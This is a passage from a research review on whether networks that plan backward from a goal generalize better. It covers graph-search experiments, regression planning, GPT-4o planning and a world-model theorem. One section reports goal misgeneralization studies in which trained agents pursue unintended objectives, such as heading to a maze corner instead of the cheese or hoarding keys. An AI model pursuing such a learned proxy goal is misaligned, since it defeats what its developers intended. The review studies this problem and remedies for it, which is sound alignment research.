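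The experiment kept the graphs, networks and amount of training data constant and changed only the order of the answer. But reversing the answer also removes the only choice, which arm to take, since each node on the way back to the centre has one predecessor. If the arms ran inward and the target were the centre, the forward order would be the easy one. The standard networks also hadn't learned to search forward and just guessed an arm, so the experiment compares a backward planner with a network that doesn't plan.

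The teacherless results come closer to testing which direction the network plans in internally, because it outputs the path from start to goal without seeing any of it. On graphs with five arms, GPT-2 Large learned the later nodes of the path before the earlier ones. This fits backward chaining, although Bachmann and Nagarajan did not examine the network's internal computation for it.

### What later training methods changed

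Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, disputes the conclusion that next-token prediction can't teach this task. Networks learned it with the answer in its original order after small changes to the training problems. One change was to train with targets anywhere along the arm and test with targets at the end. Another was to train on arms of different lengths, and a third was to train on trees and test on path-star graphs. These methods worked on small graphs but failed as the graphs grew.

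Frydenlund argues that these changes work because they break the problem into easier versions of itself. A target two steps from the centre requires part of the same backward path as a target four steps away, so the network can learn the long path in stages. The networks in the original experiment had to learn the whole path at once because the target was always the same distance from the centre, even though its number changed from graph to graph.

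Another of these experiments helps separate the effect of direction from that of difficulty. Before giving its answer, the network had to match the first node of each arm with the last, working from first to last in some versions and from last to first in others. Neither direction requires choosing between arms, yet only 4 of 80 training runs learned the task. The networks could identify the nodes at both ends but failed to connect them in either direction. Starting from the target is therefore not enough if training doesn't teach the steps in between.

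A change to the training objective can also produce backward chaining. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to predict several future tokens at once, though the trained networks still wrote one token at a time. On graphs with two arms of five nodes, predicting two tokens ahead gave 100% accuracy with 500,000 training examples, while ordinary next-token training stayed at 50% however much data they used.

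Huang and colleagues explain the difference by analysing a simplified two-layer transformer on paths of three nodes. The prompt ends with the target and then the centre. To predict the last node of the path in advance, the network only has to copy the token just before the centre, so its first layer learns to attend to the target. The second layer can then find the target in the list of edges and retrieve the node that leads to it. Next-token training instead pushes the network's attention away from the target, because it rewards the first layer only for finding the middle node, which is never in the target's place at the end of the prompt.

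An eight-layer transformer had similar attention patterns on larger graphs. But in small binary trees, where the path branches at every intermediate node and the shortcut doesn't work, next-token training also improved with more data. Multi-token training had the greatest advantage when data or network size was limited.

Two other methods teach networks to solve path-star graphs without reversing the answer. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a transformer to predict its own next internal state and reports nearly 100% accuracy on every graph shape tested. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) inserts a later node from the path into the training data as a subgoal, which helps the network choose its first move. Neither result depends on showing that the network chains backward.

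*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) still treats the original task as a standard example of next-token training failing, and attributes the failure to optimization rather than to limits on what a transformer can express. This is compatible with Frydenlund's results, because changing the training problems also changes what optimization finds. In all of these studies, success depends on what the network was trained on, so backward chaining may be one result of good training rather than a separate cause of generalization.

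### Combining familiar steps in new tasks

The path-star experiments gave the networks new targets but no new kinds of task. *Regression Planning Networks* (Xu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a backward planner could combine steps that had never appeared together in training.

The system receives an observation and a goal written as a set of facts, such as "the red door is open". One network predicts which facts must be true before the goal can be achieved, and those facts become the next goal. This repeats until another network predicts that a simple controller can reach the current goal. If a goal has several parts, the system also determines the order in which to achieve them. The researchers programmed this backward loop, so it isn't evidence that training alone would produce one, but the system learned how to perform each step of the loop from demonstrations.

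In one grid world, the system learned to open doors that might be locked and to reach a tile behind a closed but unlocked door. The test was to reach a tile behind a locked door. The backward chain goes from being on the tile to having the door open, and from there to holding the key. Each step had appeared in training, but the full sequence had not.

Xu and colleagues compared the full system with three others. A reactive planner predicted the next intermediate goal directly from the observation and the final goal. A "backward only" version left out the step of breaking a goal into parts and ordering them, and an "ordering only" version left out backward chaining. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

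| Task | Reactive | Backward only | Ordering only | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open 2 doors (trained) | 81.2 | 92.2 | 99.7 | 99.1 |
| Open 4 doors | 1.2 | 18.2 | 46.0 | 91.9 |
| Open 6 doors | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.1 | 64.3 |
| Reach a tile behind a locked door | 3.2 | 100.0 | 7.8 | 98.8 |
| Cook 3 ingredients in 2 dishes (trained) | 5.0 | 70.3 | 49.1 | 98.5 |
| Cook 6 ingredients in 3 dishes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 32.7 | 97.2 |

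The locked-room result is the strongest evidence here for backward planning. The reactive planner had mastered both training tasks, but it would have had to connect "reach the tile" directly to "pick up the key", a pair that had not appeared in its training. The backward planner could connect them through "open the door".

Backward planning helped much less with goals that had more parts than those in training. The backward planner that couldn't break up the goal opened four doors only 18.2% of the time and never opened six. Ordering the parts helped more in those tests, and the full system did best because it could both order the parts and plan backward.

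The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of direction, because none of the alternatives is a forward planner. The reactive planner doesn't work through intermediate steps, so its failure shows the value of applying a learned step repeatedly, in either direction. A forward planner could learn that holding the key makes it possible to open the door, and that opening the door makes it possible to reach the tile. It might then solve the locked room too, though it would also have to consider actions that don't help. The systems also differed in other ways, since the backward ones learned to predict preconditions and to judge which goals were within reach, while the reactive planner had only a single network.

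### Asking a language model to plan backward

Ren, Ichter and Majumdar (2024), in *Thinking Forward and Backward*, came closer to isolating the effect of direction by having the same model plan in different directions on the same problems. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to find shortest paths in graphs, transform lists of numbers, and rearrange stacks of blocks. The model could make up to six attempts at each problem and check its answers before choosing one.

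Some problems are easier to plan backward from the goal. If a bedroom is at the end of a long hallway, a robot planning backward from the bedroom has only the hallway to consider at first, while one planning forward has many ways to leave its starting point. To measure the difficulty of each direction, Ren and colleagues counted the steps needed by breadth-first search, which examines every state one move away, then every state two moves away, and so on. GPT-4o generally planned better in a given direction when the search in that direction took fewer steps.

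The model did worse overall when it had to write its plan from the goal to the start. On graphs with 12 nodes and one-way edges, it solved 62.5% of problems forward and 29.0% backward. On the block-stacking problems, it solved 39.5% forward and 20.5% backward.

Ren and colleagues then had the model swap the start and the goal, solve the new problem forward, and reverse the answer. For one-way graphs, the model also had to reverse every edge. This method also starts from the original goal, but it solved 67.0% of the 12-node one-way graphs and 34.5% of the block-stacking problems, close to the results for ordinary forward planning. The model apparently struggled with writing a plan in reverse rather than with starting from the goal.

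Randomly choosing between the original and the swapped problem for each attempt worked best in most settings. It solved 80.0% of those graphs and 48.5% of the block-stacking problems. The mixture can benefit from whichever direction is easier, but it also gives the model more varied plans to choose from. A mixture of forward plans and plans written in reverse solved 76.0% of the graphs, even though reverse plans alone did poorly.

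Because the model and the problems stay the same, these comparisons isolate the direction of writing better than the others. They don't show the direction of computation inside GPT-4o, which could work backward before it writes a forward plan. The prompt also named every goal as a target, so the experiment doesn't test how either direction handles a new standing objective. GPT-4o is several generations old, and newer models may not share its trouble with writing backward.

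### New objectives and goal misgeneralization

The experiments most relevant to standing objectives change the environment rather than giving the agent a new objective. The change makes two objectives that were equivalent in training lead to different behaviour, and the experimenters check which one the agent pursues.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the agent learned to reach the end whether or not the coin was there.

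A third environment contained keys and chests. The agent needed a key to open each chest and earned a reward only for opening chests. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so it made sense to pick up every key. In the tests there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent usually collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests.

This behaviour hints that the agent wasn't chaining backward from "open every chest", since a planner that did so would seek one key for each chest and have no reason to collect spares. The agent seems to have valued keys for their own sake. But it could still have chained backward from each key to its own position, or moved toward keys without planning at all.

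The direction of planning is unknown for all of these agents. Researchers have most closely examined the related maze network of Mini and colleagues, and they did not establish whether it plans backward, forward or at all. The experiments therefore can't show whether backward planners misgeneralize less often, and there is little reason to expect that they do. A backward planner that had learned to treat the corner as its goal would plan backward from the corner and reach it efficiently.

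Agents generalized better when the goal's location varied more in training. The maze agent was more likely to go to the cheese if the cheese had appeared in a larger region of the maze during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with coins placed at random in the last 20% of the level. The resulting agent could collect coins anywhere in the level, including places where none had appeared in training.

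However, varied training removes only the ambiguities that involve the features being varied. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained an agent to reach a yellow line and changed the line's position, the maze and the background from episode to episode. These changes ruled out the objective "go to the corner", but they left "reach something yellow" and "reach a line" as hard to tell apart as the objectives in Hubinger and colleagues' red-door example.

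*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls levels that separate the intended objective from a rival "distinguishing levels". In its version of the keys environment, levels with 3 keys and 10 chests mostly don't distinguish an agent that wants only chests from one that also wants keys, because collecting the keys serves both objectives. Levels with 10 keys and 3 chests mostly do, because an agent that wants keys will take long detours to collect them. As a remedy, the paper proposes concentrating training on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. This targets what the agent learns to pursue but doesn't determine its direction of planning.

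### What competence across many goals requires

The evidence so far concerns particular networks. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) conclude from a proof that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, whatever its design or training.

The agent in their theorem receives a goal as an input and chooses actions. A goal can have several stages, such as reaching one state and then another, and it can offer alternatives. The theorem assumes that the agent's chance of success on every goal with up to *n* stages is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If *P* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, an outsider can work out an estimate *P̂* from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

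|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

Suppose *P* is 0.5 and the agent does at least 90% as well as possible. The error is then at most 0.24 with goals of up to 11 stages, and at most 0.11 with 51 stages. If every action has only one possible outcome, as in the seven-node tree, *P* is always 0 or 1 and the error is zero.

In the proof, the agent repeatedly chooses between two goals that it can't pursue together. For example, one goal might require an uncertain action to succeed at most five times in ten attempts, and the other might require more than five successes. A competent agent chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve, so its choice reveals something about the action's probability of success. By changing the threshold and having the agent choose again, Richens and colleagues can narrow down that probability without looking inside the agent.

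These choices rule out an agent that wanders until it succeeds. A blind search could eventually reach any node, but that doesn't help the agent decide which of two incompatible goals it is more likely to achieve. The result also excludes agents whose goals concern only the immediate outcome of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect behaviour on such goals reveals nothing about the transition probabilities.

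The theorem assumes that an agent is competent at every goal of a certain length, but few agents are. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely on some goals but did well on average. They could still recover a good model of the environment from these agents, and the model improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) addresses the same problem by replacing the guarantee for the whole environment with separate guarantees for individual transitions, based on how well the agent handles goals that involve them.

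The theorem connects broad competence with a model of transitions, which doesn't depend on the goal. Forward expansion and Pre can use that model equally well, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer backward chaining. It proves that an agent's choices contain the information in the model, but Richens and colleagues stress that it doesn't show whether the agent uses the model to plan.

The theorem also does not explain how an agent comes to accept many goals, since it assumes that the goal is already an input. The agents that misgeneralized did not take their standing objective as an input, and becoming competent at navigating mazes did not change that.

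### Separable goals and varied training

These results suggest a rival hypothesis, that a network may generalize to new goals if the goal enters as a separate variable and training varied it, whichever direction the network plans in. The fairest tests change only one of these factors.

Variety in training goals predicted generalization in two such tests. Moving the coin around during training made the CoinRun agent robust to new positions, and moving the target along the arm let Frydenlund's networks learn path-star graphs. Both experiments changed the range of training goals without prescribing a direction of planning. Systems that plan in different directions also fit the hypothesis. Agostinelli and colleagues trained their heuristic on a wide variety of goals, and it guides a forward search to nearly any goal in its puzzle. The Sokoban network, which chains partly backward, handles extra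 targets but has no input for a new objective.

But a separate, varied goal isn't always enough. In the original path-star experiment, the target was a separate token and changed with every graph, yet the networks only guessed. Xu and colleagues' reactive planner received the same goals as the backward planner but could not reach the tile behind the locked door. Wang and colleagues' networks trained on many targets and still failed on unseen pairs. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) treats that failure as a problem of combining path segments and tries to correct it by changing the training objective and architecture.

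In each of these failures, the network had not learned a reusable step. Backward chaining reuses a step, which explains why it did so well in the locked room. Forward search can do this too, since the version by Yang and colleagues extends to deeper trees after training on trees of depth 2. Direction therefore matters most when the target's relation to the start did not appear in training, and even then it may matter only because the planner repeats a step that works for every goal.

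The rival hypothesis predicts generalization to a new target of a familiar kind better than direction does, if training varied the targets in the same way the test does. Training on graphs with different target node numbers, for example, doesn't prepare a network for targets at a different distance. Direction has no demonstrated predictive value for a new standing objective, where generalization depends on whether the objective enters through an input that training varied. An agent that accepts goals such as "open every chest" and "collect every key" can treat a switch between them as a new target, but for an agent trained only on chests, the switch is a new standing objective.

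A direct comparison would train a forward and a backward version of Xu and colleagues' system on the same demonstrations, with the same ability to break goals into parts. Each version would be trained once on a narrow range of goals and once on a wide one. Some test tasks would have a bottleneck near the start and others near the goal, so that the layout favored neither direction. If the range of training goals affected the results much more than direction did, that would support the rival hypothesis, which no existing experiment has tested in this way.
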